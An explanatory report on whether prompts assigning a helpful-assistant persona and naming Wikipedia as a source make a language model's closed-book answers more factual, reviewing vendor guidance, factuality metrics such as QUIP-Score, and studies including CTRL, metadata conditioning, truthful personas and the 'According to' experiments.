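# Telling a language model to be a helpful assistant that uses Wikipedia: does it make answers more factual?

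## The prompt, its parts and the ways factuality is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. The text that a person gives it is the prompt. Many people open their prompts by giving the model a role and naming a source they trust, in the hope that the answers will contain fewer mistakes. A typical example runs:

> You are a helpful assistant. You use Wikipedia as your reference. Cite your sources.

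The prompt has three parts. "You are a helpful assistant" gives the model a persona, which is a role; another example is "an expert in history". "You use Wikipedia as your reference" is an according-to prompt, an instruction that names a source without attaching any text from it. A shorter form is "Answer according to Wikipedia". "Cite your sources" is a citation request, an instruction to list the references that support an answer. One part might help while another does harm, so comparing the full prompt with no prompt doesn't show which part caused any difference.

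### Base models, chat models and system prompts

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the text is "The dog jumped over the", and the next token might be "fence" with a probability of 0.77, "ledge" with 0.12 or "blanket" with 0.03. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

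A base model has been trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may well answer, but it may also write more questions, because quizzes and exam papers look like that. People who worked with base models therefore wrote prompts whose most likely continuation was an answer. OpenAI opened its base model GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020 and also offered ready-made prompts. Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* showed readers how to load them from a menu. The prompt for question answering began "I am a highly intelligent question answering bot". It then stated that the bot would answer any question rooted in truth and reply "Unknown" to nonsense and trick questions. Sample questions and answers followed, including a figure for American life expectancy and "Unknown" for the square root of a banana.

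*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of popular misconceptions, took its default prompt from OpenAI's question-answering prompt. That prompt already combined a role with permission to decline, so a better score could have come from either.

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, have been trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. "You are a helpful assistant" therefore describes how a chat model already behaves, while a base model needs the prompt to behave that way. For this reason alone, results from one kind of model may not apply to the other.

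Developers who build a product on a chat model usually put the persona in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. ChatGPT's default system prompt included the words "You are a helpful assistant", according to *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI (2024) uses "developer" for what it formerly called "system" messages. According to OpenAI's current documentation on prompt engineering, its models give developer messages priority over user messages. The same documentation uses "role" for the type of message (developer, user or assistant), not for a persona.

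### Naming Wikipedia gives no access to it

Closed-book answering means answering from what the model learned in training, without search and without documents in the prompt. A model given only the example prompt is answering closed-book. It may have processed a lot of Wikipedia during training, but it can reproduce only some passages from the numerical weights that training produced, and it has no article to check.

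Anthropic made the same distinction to its customers in 2024, when *Minimizing hallucinations* explained that Claude had read a lot on the internet but "does not have internet access". Real access requires tools outside the model. In 2022 Riley Goodside, a prompt designer, wrote a long GPT-3 prompt that included a working Wikipedia lookup, and *You are GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described how it ran. GPT-3 wrote commands in the programming language Python, and the operator pasted them into a live session and then pasted the results back into the prompt. Goodside also had to make GPT-3 stop generating at the marker that opens a result, because it could otherwise have made up the lookup's output and continued.

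Models newer than GPT-3 still carry that risk. Google warns in its prompting guide for Gemini 3 that a model asked to do something it can't, such as open a live web address, may generate plausible but incorrect information in an attempt to satisfy the request. Google recommends splitting the task into two steps, so that the model first checks whether it has the access it needs and answers only if it does. An instruction to "use Wikipedia" can lead to the same kind of failure, since an answer in the style of an encyclopedia looks much the same whether or not the model consulted one.

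Developers usually give a model a source through retrieval, in which software fetches documents and places their text in the prompt before the model answers. Google sells tools that connect a model to web search, a company's own website and private document collections. If a developer has connected a search tool, the sentence about Wikipedia could lead the model to look up articles. A test of the prompt would then also be testing retrieval, so it would be of little use for judging what the sentence does on its own.

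### What developers advised in 2026

Anthropic has changed how it describes the value of a persona. In late 2025 it still listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the benefits of giving Claude a role, with legal analysis and financial modelling as examples. Its main illustration compared two reviews of a software contract. Claude found the agreement standard when it had no role, but as general counsel of a large technology company it called the terms grossly unfavourable and recommended rejecting them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because the second prompt also mentioned that the software would serve as core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. Both prompts also included the contract, so the comparison tests careful reading rather than recall of facts.

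By November 2026 the claim was narrower. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and its passage on roles does not mention accuracy. Elsewhere, the guide says that well-chosen worked examples improve accuracy. The wording may have changed because of test results or only because an editor shortened it, and neither the old passage nor the new one reports an experiment.

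OpenAI still recommends giving the model a role. The template in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* opens with one or two sentences on the model's function, context and job. The Decoder, a technology news site, took this as a reply to prompt writers who had dismissed role definitions as unnecessary or even harmful in newer models. But OpenAI's advice there is about getting a task done. It does not claim that a role adds correct facts, and it treats personality as a matter of how the assistant sounds. Its newer advice, in *Using GPT-6.2*, covers writing style, finishing tasks, coding and front-end design, and gives no guidance on personas or named sources for accuracy.

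Google warns in the same prompting guide that Gemini 3 will sometimes ignore other instructions to stay in an assigned persona. "A helpful assistant" is a mild persona that probably conflicts with few instructions, but a more vivid one could lead the model to ignore the request for citations.

The companies largely agree about sources, and their advice concerns text supplied to the model. OpenAI states in its guide to citation formatting that a model cannot cite material that the developer has not presented clearly. It recommends giving every document or passage a stable identifier and instructing the model never to invent one. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends having Claude extract exact quotations from a long document, base its analysis on them, and remove any claim it cannot support with a quotation. Google's Gemini 3 guide includes a persona that sounds similar to the one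 in the example prompt, "a strictly grounded assistant", but the rest of Google's prompt confines the model to facts in a supplied text. Google's general page on prompt design more bluntly advises developers to "[a]void relying on models to generate factual information."

Anthropic's advice to give Claude explicit permission to answer "I don't know" does apply to closed-book questions. Anthropic says this can drastically reduce false information, though it gives no figures. The claim is plausible, but making fewer false statements is only one of several things people mean by a more factual answer.

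### Five outcomes

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the model's score, as on a test with no penalty for wrong answers.

Truthfulness is the share of answers that assert nothing false. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" and "No comment" as truthful, along with true but irrelevant statements. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they score informativeness separately. They loosely compare truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall, which for a search engine are the share of its results that are relevant and the share of all relevant pages that it returns. Under their strict standard for truth, a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as one about the character of people born under Libra,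 counts as false.

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. A prompt can raise the abstention rate without changing what the model has learned, so a study has to report that rate beside its other figures. Some answers are hard to classify, such as one that begins "I'm not certain" and then gives a date, and two studies may count them differently.

QUIP-Score, the measure most relevant to according-to prompts, is the share of an answer's 25-character sequences that appear verbatim in a chosen body of text, such as Wikipedia. It measures overlap in wording rather than truth, so a correct answer in different words might score close to zero. A false answer can also score high. If a model copies a 200-character sentence from Wikipedia but gets one digit of a date wrong, the error changes at most 25 of the sentence's 176 sequences, and the sentence still scores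 about 86%.

Checking a citation means checking that the reference exists and that it supports the claim. Wikipedia citations pass the first check easily, because nearly every well-known person, place and event has an article, and a model can name a real one by repeating the subject of the question. The article may still not support the answer. Articles also change, so a reader who checks a citation may find different text from what the model was trained on. The two checks don't establish whether an answer is correct, because a model can give an invented reference for a correct answer or accurately cite a source that is wrong.

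"Hallucination" can refer to more than one of these outcomes. In this report it means a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support, but researchers and companies define it differently. Anthropic uses it for both factual errors and text that is inconsistent with the context the model received. In closed-book answering, the model receives no document to contradict, so only factual errors apply.

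### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under each of three prompts, and every answer is right, wrong or a refusal. Truthfulness is then the number of right answers plus refusals.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Truthfulness | Accuracy among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
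| B | 55 | 15 | 30 | 55% | 85% | 79% |
| C | 42 | 28 | 30 | 42% | 72% | 60% |

Moving from prompt A to prompt B lowers accuracy by five points and raises truthfulness by 25. B therefore looks worse than A if only accuracy is measured, and much better if only truthfulness is. The last column, the share of attempted questions answered correctly (55 out of 70 for B), is also higher for B.

Prompt C shows how much of such a gain can come from answering fewer questions. The model behaves as it does under A, except that it declines 30 questions at random. On average, it withholds 18 answers that would have been right and 12 that would have been wrong. Truthfulness still rises from 60% to 72%. Accuracy among attempted answers stays at 60%, because random refusals remove right and wrong answers in proportion.

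Under prompt B that figure rises, so the refusals are selective. If B changed nothing except which questions the model attempted, 25 of its 30 refusals replaced wrong answers and five replaced right ones. We cannot confirm this from the totals, because B might also have corrected ten wrong answers and made ten right ones wrong, which only a question-by-question comparison would reveal. The totals also do not cover references, so all 55 right answers under B could cite articles that do not exist.

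Which prompt is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer earns one point, each refusal earns nothing, and each wrong answer loses *c* points. Prompt A then scores 60 − 40*c* and prompt B scores 55 − 15*c*, so they are equal when *c* is 0.2. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses, *c* is 0 and A is better. For someone checking the dose of a medicine, *c* is far above 0.2 and B is much better.

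## Why a few words of framing can change the facts a model states

In closed-book answering, the example prompt can only change how the model uses what it has already learned. A common explanation starts with the training text, which includes encyclopedias, newspapers, fan fiction, product reviews and forum arguments that differ in what they claim as well as how they sound. To predict the next token well, a model has to respond to signs of what kind of text it is continuing, and a few words at the start of a prompt can be one of those signs.

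### A weighted mixture of sources

Suppose that all text comes from a few kinds of source, and let *s* stand for any one of them. The probability that the model gives a particular answer is then

> P(answer | question, frame) = Σₛ P(s | question, frame) × P(answer | question, s)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σₛ means "add up over every kind of source s". The frame is the wording around the question, such as "You use Wikipedia as your reference". P(s | question, frame) is the weight on one kind of source after the model has processed the question and the frame, and the weights add up to 1. P(answer | question, s) is the probability that text from that kind of source would give the answer.

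Suppose the answer to a question is correct with probability 0.9 in encyclopedic text and 0.5 in forum text. Without a frame, the model gives encyclopedic text a weight of 0.4 and forum text a weight of 0.6, so its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If naming Wikipedia raises the encyclopedic weight to 0.8, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, even though the model has learned nothing new.

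If both kinds of text would answer an obscure question correctly with probability 0.1, accuracy is 0.1 whatever the weights are. The frame can still change the style, so the user gets answers that read like an encyclopedia but are wrong nine times out of ten. A weighted average can never exceed its largest component, so on this account framing can select among things the model has learned but cannot add knowledge.

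Framing can also make answers less accurate. Forum posts may be more accurate than any encyclopedia on how to clear a jam in a particular printer. If forum text is right with probability 0.6 and encyclopedic text with probability 0.3, the same shift in weights lowers accuracy from 0.48 to 0.36.

The gain also depends on the starting weights. If the encyclopedic weight for the original question were already 0.95, accuracy would be 0.88, and even a perfect frame could add only 0.02. Chat models may be close to this weight because developers train them to give informative answers in a neutral tone.

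The formula assumes that once the source is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on the frame. Probability theory doesn't require this, and the assumption is wrong for some prompts. "Say 'Unknown' if you are not sure" changes the answer directly, and a request to work step by step may let a model derive something that no source contained. A real model also has no list of sources with a weight for each. To test the account, researchers need a model for which they know the source of each training text.

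### Models trained with the source written on the text

One way to build such a model is to put the source at the start of every training text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this in *CTRL* with 140 gigabytes of text, starting each sequence with a control code such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a story with a frightened narrator under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the Reviews code.

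The codes could also change the facts the model stated. For some of the training text, the code was the page's full web address. Keskar and colleagues made up CNN addresses for a story about a US president meeting the British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

However, the Wikipedia label didn't guarantee Wikipedia's accuracy. With that label, the model continued "Anarchism is" with a sober definition, then credited the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with a book called *The Poverty of Philosophy*, dated 1844. Karl Marx wrote that book as an attack on Proudhon and published it in 1847. One sample can't establish an error rate, but this is the kind of mistake to expect from a model that has learned a source's style better than its contents.

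Keskar and colleagues also used the model to identify a text's likely source by comparing how probable the text was under each code. The ranking was sensitive to small details. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top source from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations. If the weights in the mixture change this easily, small changes to a prompt could have unintended effects. Keskar and colleagues warned that these rankings do not measure truth, since competing claims often appear in the same source.

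Labels can also affect how much a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial biographies, which let them estimate how many bits of factual information a model had stored. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training text was useful biographies. The rest was junk biographies, covering so many people that the model saw each one too rarely to learn it. These models stored up to 20 times less useful information than models trained without the junk, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in both cases. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the gap shrank to a factor of two.

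The token contained no information about quality, so the models must have learned during training that the text it marked was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that Wikipedia's web address could have the same effect in real training data. In the mixture, this would improve the answers that a source gives, P(answer | question, s). Adding "Wikipedia" to a prompt after training can only change the weights on the sources.

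In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. It averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, while a model trained the ordinary way on the same amount of text averaged 55.7%.

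They then put a web address in front of the test questions, which is much closer to the example prompt. For each test they invented a suitable site, such as a fact quiz or a fact-checking page. The address raised the score of the model trained with labels from 56.7% to 57.2%. The ordinary model's score rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, a change no larger than the variation they found when they repeated the end of its training with different data.

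The average stayed flat, but scores on individual tests moved in both directions. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary model's score rose from 35.2% to 37.1% with the address of the invented fact-checking site. On an easy science test, its score fell from 75.1% to 73.8% with the address of an invented science quiz. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so neither change should carry much weight.

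Each prompt in these tests also contained five worked examples, which already show what kind of text should follow. Gao and colleagues removed the examples to see the effect of the address more clearly, and compared the addresses of two real sites, the anonymous message board 4chan and the trivia site Fact Monster. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the model trained with labels.

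| Test | No address | 4chan | Fact Monster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

Naming Fact Monster as the source gave higher accuracy than naming 4chan on every test, with a difference of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. This is the best evidence here that naming a source can change accuracy without supplying any text from it. But the model was small and had seen such labels throughout most of its training. Gao and colleagues also did not study how labels interact with the further training that produces a chat model.

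They tested Wikipedia's address only for its effect on offensive content. They had each model write 4,096 short texts from an empty prompt and 4,096 after the address, then scored the texts with an automatic toxicity classifier. The address lowered the scores of both models, especially the one trained with labels. So even an ordinary base model can shift its tone after an encyclopedia's web address. The experiment did not test whether the address also made the texts more accurate.

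When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, they again got an average of 56.7%. Labels therefore help in training by showing which documents belong together, whatever the label is. A user who names Wikipedia, however, relies on the model having learned to connect that name with the way Wikipedia's articles read. Wikipedia was the most common site in Gao and colleagues' training data, but it accounted for only about one document in 400.

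Other experiments suggest that the type of label matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens of text labeled with web addresses matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while topic and quality labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finely graded quality scores did help, so the earlier quality labels may have been too coarse.

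Training with labels can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial grammars, in which the researchers controlled the hidden source of every text. Labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the source from little text. Many factual questions are only one sentence long, so a model trained this way might depend more on the user naming the source.

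### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Most of these experiments tell the model where a text came from. Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the wording. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this inference explains how models separate truth from falsehood when nobody has marked the training text as true or false. Reliable sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times* agree on many facts and may also share a formal style. The paper calls such a group of sources a persona, which is broader than a role in a prompt. A model that has learned this persona could detect its features in a question and give the kind of answer those sources would give.

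Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from 2023, with questions from TruthfulQA. They first trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier used only the activations for the question, before the model had begun its answer. It predicted whether the answer would be truthful with a score of about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which was better than guessing. They think the classifier may have picked up the style of the question or a false premise in it.

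The researchers then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers' own ratings. Training on false answers lowered it to 10% according to the automatic judge. The training and test questions had no facts in common. Learning that blood type doesn't determine personality, for example, doesn't help answer a question about climate. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain either, because training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement.

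But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so Alpaca might partly have learned to reject the premises of questions. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers still lowered it to 31%. It seems to have been easier to make Alpaca generally untruthful than generally truthful.

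Joshi and colleagues also tried putting examples in the prompt, with no further training. Twenty questions with truthful answers raised truthfulness substantially, but ten did not. Text in a prompt can therefore produce the effect, though twenty examples give the model much more information than a sentence assigning it a role.

Joshi and colleagues saw selection most clearly in a tiny model that they trained on arithmetic. Every equation began with a symbol for the agent that had supposedly written it, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. The true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 gave 5, and the false one subtraction, so that they gave 1. Some agents mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. The model carried an agent's habits over to an operator that it had never seen that agent use. When the researchers scattered the true meanings among the agents,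 so that no group was reliable throughout, the model no longer did this consistently.

Classifiers could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it responded. The correct answer was available even when the agent symbol led the model to output the false one, as the mixture account predicts. But real text rarely identifies its author so clearly, and in this toy world true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

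The hypothesis also covers only falsehoods that occur in the training text. Joshi and colleagues explicitly exclude hallucinations that a model makes up. The training text probably contains both a popular misconception and its correction, so a frame can affect which one the model states. But the text may not contain the correct birthday of an obscure person.

### How a chat model comes to decline

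For questions of that kind, the best available answer is "I don't know". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how such answers arise in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the text lacked the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. When asked in the normal chat format which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him.

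To trace the difference, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute model out of components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They mapped how the features influence one another, then checked the map by strengthening or weakening the same features in Claude itself. They found that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this group, which is why the model could answer "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found internal signals of whether a model recognises a person or thing.

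The interventions mostly fitted this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

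Lindsey and colleagues also used it to examine an invented reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although Claude could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened those features enough, Claude declined the question about Karpathy too. Recognising a name can therefore switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even when it lacks the particular fact.

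Through this mechanism, a frame could make the model more or less likely to answer at all, as well as shift weight between sources. Because Wikipedia is a familiar name, "You use Wikipedia as your reference" might conceivably weaken the default. The experiments didn't test this, because they varied the person in the question and the format of the conversation, but not the source or persona. They do show that the chat format activates the default even without "You are a helpful assistant".

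### Where the assistant sits among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent the assistant character. The newest, Qwen 3, dates from 2025, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and asked the models the same 240 questions under every prompt. They then averaged the models' activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

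In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant. The default assistant was very close to the consultant end, so a chat model with no persona in its prompt is already near the expert roles that people assign in the hope of better answers. On this evidence, "You are a helpful assistant" should move it very little, and "You are an analyst" not much further. Closeness on this scale means only that the activations are similar, and only benchmark tests can establish whether the answers are equally accurate.

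Lu and colleagues also ran the chat version's responses through the base version of Gemma and found nearly the same directions. This suggests that chat training selects a character from a range the base model has already learned. However, the base model was processing text the chat model had written, so the comparison shows that the base model can represent the differences between characters, but not whether a sentence in a prompt would make it answer like the assistant.

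To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues shifted the models' activations along it while the models responded. With a small push away from the assistant, models given a role such as lawyer or researcher were more likely to stop identifying as an AI and speak fully as that person. Larger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The direction therefore helps control which character a model adopts. Lu and colleagues scored these responses for role-playing, so the experiment provides no evidence about factual accuracy. They also chose the size of the push, and a system prompt might move the activations by a different amount or in another direction.

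In longer conversations, the models sometimes drifted away from the assistant character without any such push. This tended to happen when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in their default character. A short factual question resembles those tasks, so a reminder to be a helpful assistant would usually have little drift to correct.

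## Telling the model to answer from Wikipedia

Gao and colleagues put a web address in front of the text, which helped most in a model that had seen such labels throughout training. People who use chat models usually write an instruction instead, such as "Answer according to Wikipedia". In *According to* (2023), Weller, Marone and colleagues tested this kind of instruction on models with between 220 million and 175 billion parameters. They called it according-to prompting, after the journalist's phrase "according to sources". They published the final version in March 2024, but all the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. The models answered closed-book throughout, meaning they could not look anything up.

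Large models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. Weller and colleagues hoped that an instruction could direct this ability towards a source people trust, on the assumption that a model quoting a good source isn't making something up. They tested at length whether the instruction makes models quote more, but gave much less attention to whether it leads them to make fewer false statements, which is what most people who use the prompt want.

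### How QUIP-Score works

Weller and colleagues devised QUIP-Score for this study. For an answer Y and a body of text C, the formula is

> QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character sequences in Y that also occur in C) ÷ (all 25-character sequences in Y)

The 25-character sequences overlap, each starting one character after the one before, so an answer of 60 characters contains 60 − 25 + 1 = 36 of them. If 18 of these occur somewhere in Wikipedia, the answer scores 18 ÷ 36 = 0.5. A single copied run of 42 characters is enough to reach that score, because it contains 18 sequences.

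The score favours long quotations. If the same 60 characters are made up of two 30-character phrases from different articles, each phrase contains six sequences, and the sequences that run across the join are unlikely to occur in any article. The answer will probably score only 12 ÷ 36, or 33%, even though the model copied every character.

To check for matches, Weller and colleagues used the March 2020 English Wikipedia from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They estimated that an ordinary lookup table for all its sequences would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so they used a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can test whether a sequence is in a collection without storing the sequence. A match has to be exact, including capitals and spaces, so they treat the score as a lower bound on how much a model quotes.

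Text unrelated to Wikipedia still scores above zero because many sequences of about five words are common in English. In a check on 1,000 documents of each kind, Wikipedia pages averaged 99.9% and random documents from the Pile averaged 17.0%. A score of 33% is therefore only 16 points above the average for random documents.

### The questions and the baseline

Weller and colleagues used four sets of questions that Wikipedia can help answer. TriviaQA comes from trivia websites and Natural Questions from Google searches. HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations about a paragraph long.

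TriviaQA and Natural Questions use exact match, the percentage of answers that match an accepted answer. This is close to accuracy, though a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. HotpotQA uses F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. ELI5 uses ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference answer from Reddit. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of factual accuracy in this case, because an answer that reads more like Wikipedia will tend to read less like Reddit, whether or not it is true.

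A short answer such as "Paris" contains no 25-character sequence, so for the three sets with short answers, the researchers asked the models for an answer followed by an explanation and calculated QUIP-Score on the explanation. With or without the Wikipedia instruction, the request began "You are a highly intelligent & complex question-answer generative model", a persona much like the one in OpenAI's old GPT-3 prompt. The baseline, which Weller and colleagues call the null prompt, therefore includes a role but names no source. This helps isolate the effect of naming a source, but these experiments can't show what the role contributed.

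The order of the output also matters, because quotes in the explanation can't improve an answer the model has already given. If exact match rises, the instruction must have affected the answer in some other way, perhaps by giving more weight to encyclopedic text, as the mixture account describes.

Extra words can change a model's output regardless of their meaning. To rule this out as the explanation, Weller and colleagues also wrote instructions to use Reddit or Github (a site for sharing computer code), and one to avoid Wikipedia. They put every instruction after the question because that had worked best in early trials. The example prompt at the start of this report names Wikipedia before the question, so its effect might be weaker.

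### What ChatGPT did

The table gives the results for ChatGPT in percent. It leaves out three prompts that claimed expertise or a lookup.

| Instruction after the question | TriviaQA exact match | Natural Questions exact match | HotpotQA F1 | ELI5 ROUGE-L | TriviaQA QUIP | Natural Questions QUIP | HotpotQA QUIP | ELI5 QUIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 32.9 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
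| "Based on evidence from Wikipedia:" | 77.3 | 34.0 | 35.9 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| "Reference Wikipedia when answering the following question." | 75.9 | 34.4 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 25.7 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 78.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 21.7 | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.2 | 26.5 |
| "Respond by using information from Wikipedia in your response." | 76.3 | 32.9 | 36.1 | 21.9 | 34.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 26.3 |
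| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 76.6 | 33.9 | 36.2 | 21.5 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 75.8 | 31.6 | 35.0 | 22.2 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| "Respond by using information from Github in your response." | 74.3 | 32.4 | 33.7 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| "Respond without using any information from Wikipedia in your response." | 76.9 | 32.0 | 32.9 | 22.1 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

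ChatGPT responded to the meaning of the instruction. Most of the Wikipedia instructions raised QUIP-Score, and the one with the word "only" raised it most on all four sets. Naming Reddit lowered it on all four. The instructions are similar in length, so extra words alone can't explain the difference.

Telling the model to avoid Wikipedia had surprisingly little effect. It lowered QUIP-Score on Natural Questions by 0.8 points, while naming Reddit lowered the score by 6.3. This may be because the instruction to avoid Wikipedia doesn't suggest another way to write, as naming Reddit does.

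Accuracy changed much less than wording. Across the nine rows, QUIP-Score on Natural Questions varies by 10.5 points and exact match by 3.2. "Answer according to Wikipedia" had the best result on all three short-answer sets, beating no instruction by 1.0 point on TriviaQA, 1.9 on Natural Questions and 0.9 on HotpotQA. Weller and colleagues report these gains as up to 6% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on HotpotQA, but those percentages are relative. On Natural Questions, the score rose from 32.9 to 34.8, an increase of about 6%.

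The table has no margins of error. The first version of *According to* (2023) lists 3,360 questions for Natural Questions and about 7,000 for TriviaQA, so the best gains are about 64 and 70 more correct answers. Differences of this size could easily be partly luck, especially since they come from the best of several prompts tested on the same questions. A fair test would choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure it on another.

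More quoting also didn't reliably go with more correct answers. The "only" instruction raised QUIP-Score on TriviaQA by 4.1 points, while exact match fell from 77.8 to 76.6. On Natural Questions, "Respond by using information from Wikipedia in your response" raised QUIP-Score by 2.5 points without changing exact match, while "Based on evidence from Wikipedia:" raised exact match by 1.1 points without changing QUIP-Score.

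ChatGPT's lower accuracy on TriviaQA may reflect more refusals rather than more false statements. A model told to use only what it can attribute to Wikipedia might decline to answer more often, and exact match counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Weller and colleagues don't report refusals, so the answers could have become more truthful even as accuracy fell.

### Other models

Weller and colleagues tested the other models with no instruction and with the "only" instruction, which had made ChatGPT quote the most. They didn't test those models with "Answer according to Wikipedia", which had the better accuracy.

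The largest gains in accuracy came from Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its exact match rose from 24.3 to 29.3 on Natural Questions and from 68.2 to 71.8 on TriviaQA, and its F1 on HotpotQA rose from 29.2 to 31.3. The five-point gain on Natural Questions is about 168 more correct answers out of 3,360, which is hard to attribute to chance. Some of the gain could still come from how the answers were worded. If the instruction led the model to write "1969" instead of "It was in 1969", its exact match score would rise even though the answer was no more accurate.

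The study has no accuracy result for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 only on ELI5, where its QUIP-Score rose from 21.0 to 24.7.

The results for the smaller models also don't test whether the instruction makes answers more accurate. Models with fewer than about 15 billion parameters couldn't reliably produce an answer and an explanation in a single response, so Weller and colleagues asked them for the answer first, then showed them that answer and asked for an explanation. They added the Wikipedia instruction only to the second request, so it couldn't change the answer. Koala, a small chat model, scored 17.2 on TriviaQA with and without the instruction, and FLAN-T5 XXL, an instruction-following model from Google, scored 31.5 both times. The scores of a third small model, GPT-J Instruct, differ by a tenth of a point on two datasets, possibly because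 the researchers generated its answers again.

ELI5 has no separate short answer, so the instruction could affect everything the small models wrote for it. FLAN-T5 XXL's QUIP-Score doubled, from 14.9 to 30.6. The paper reports that such prompts increase overlap by 5 to 105%, and the 105% comes from this result.

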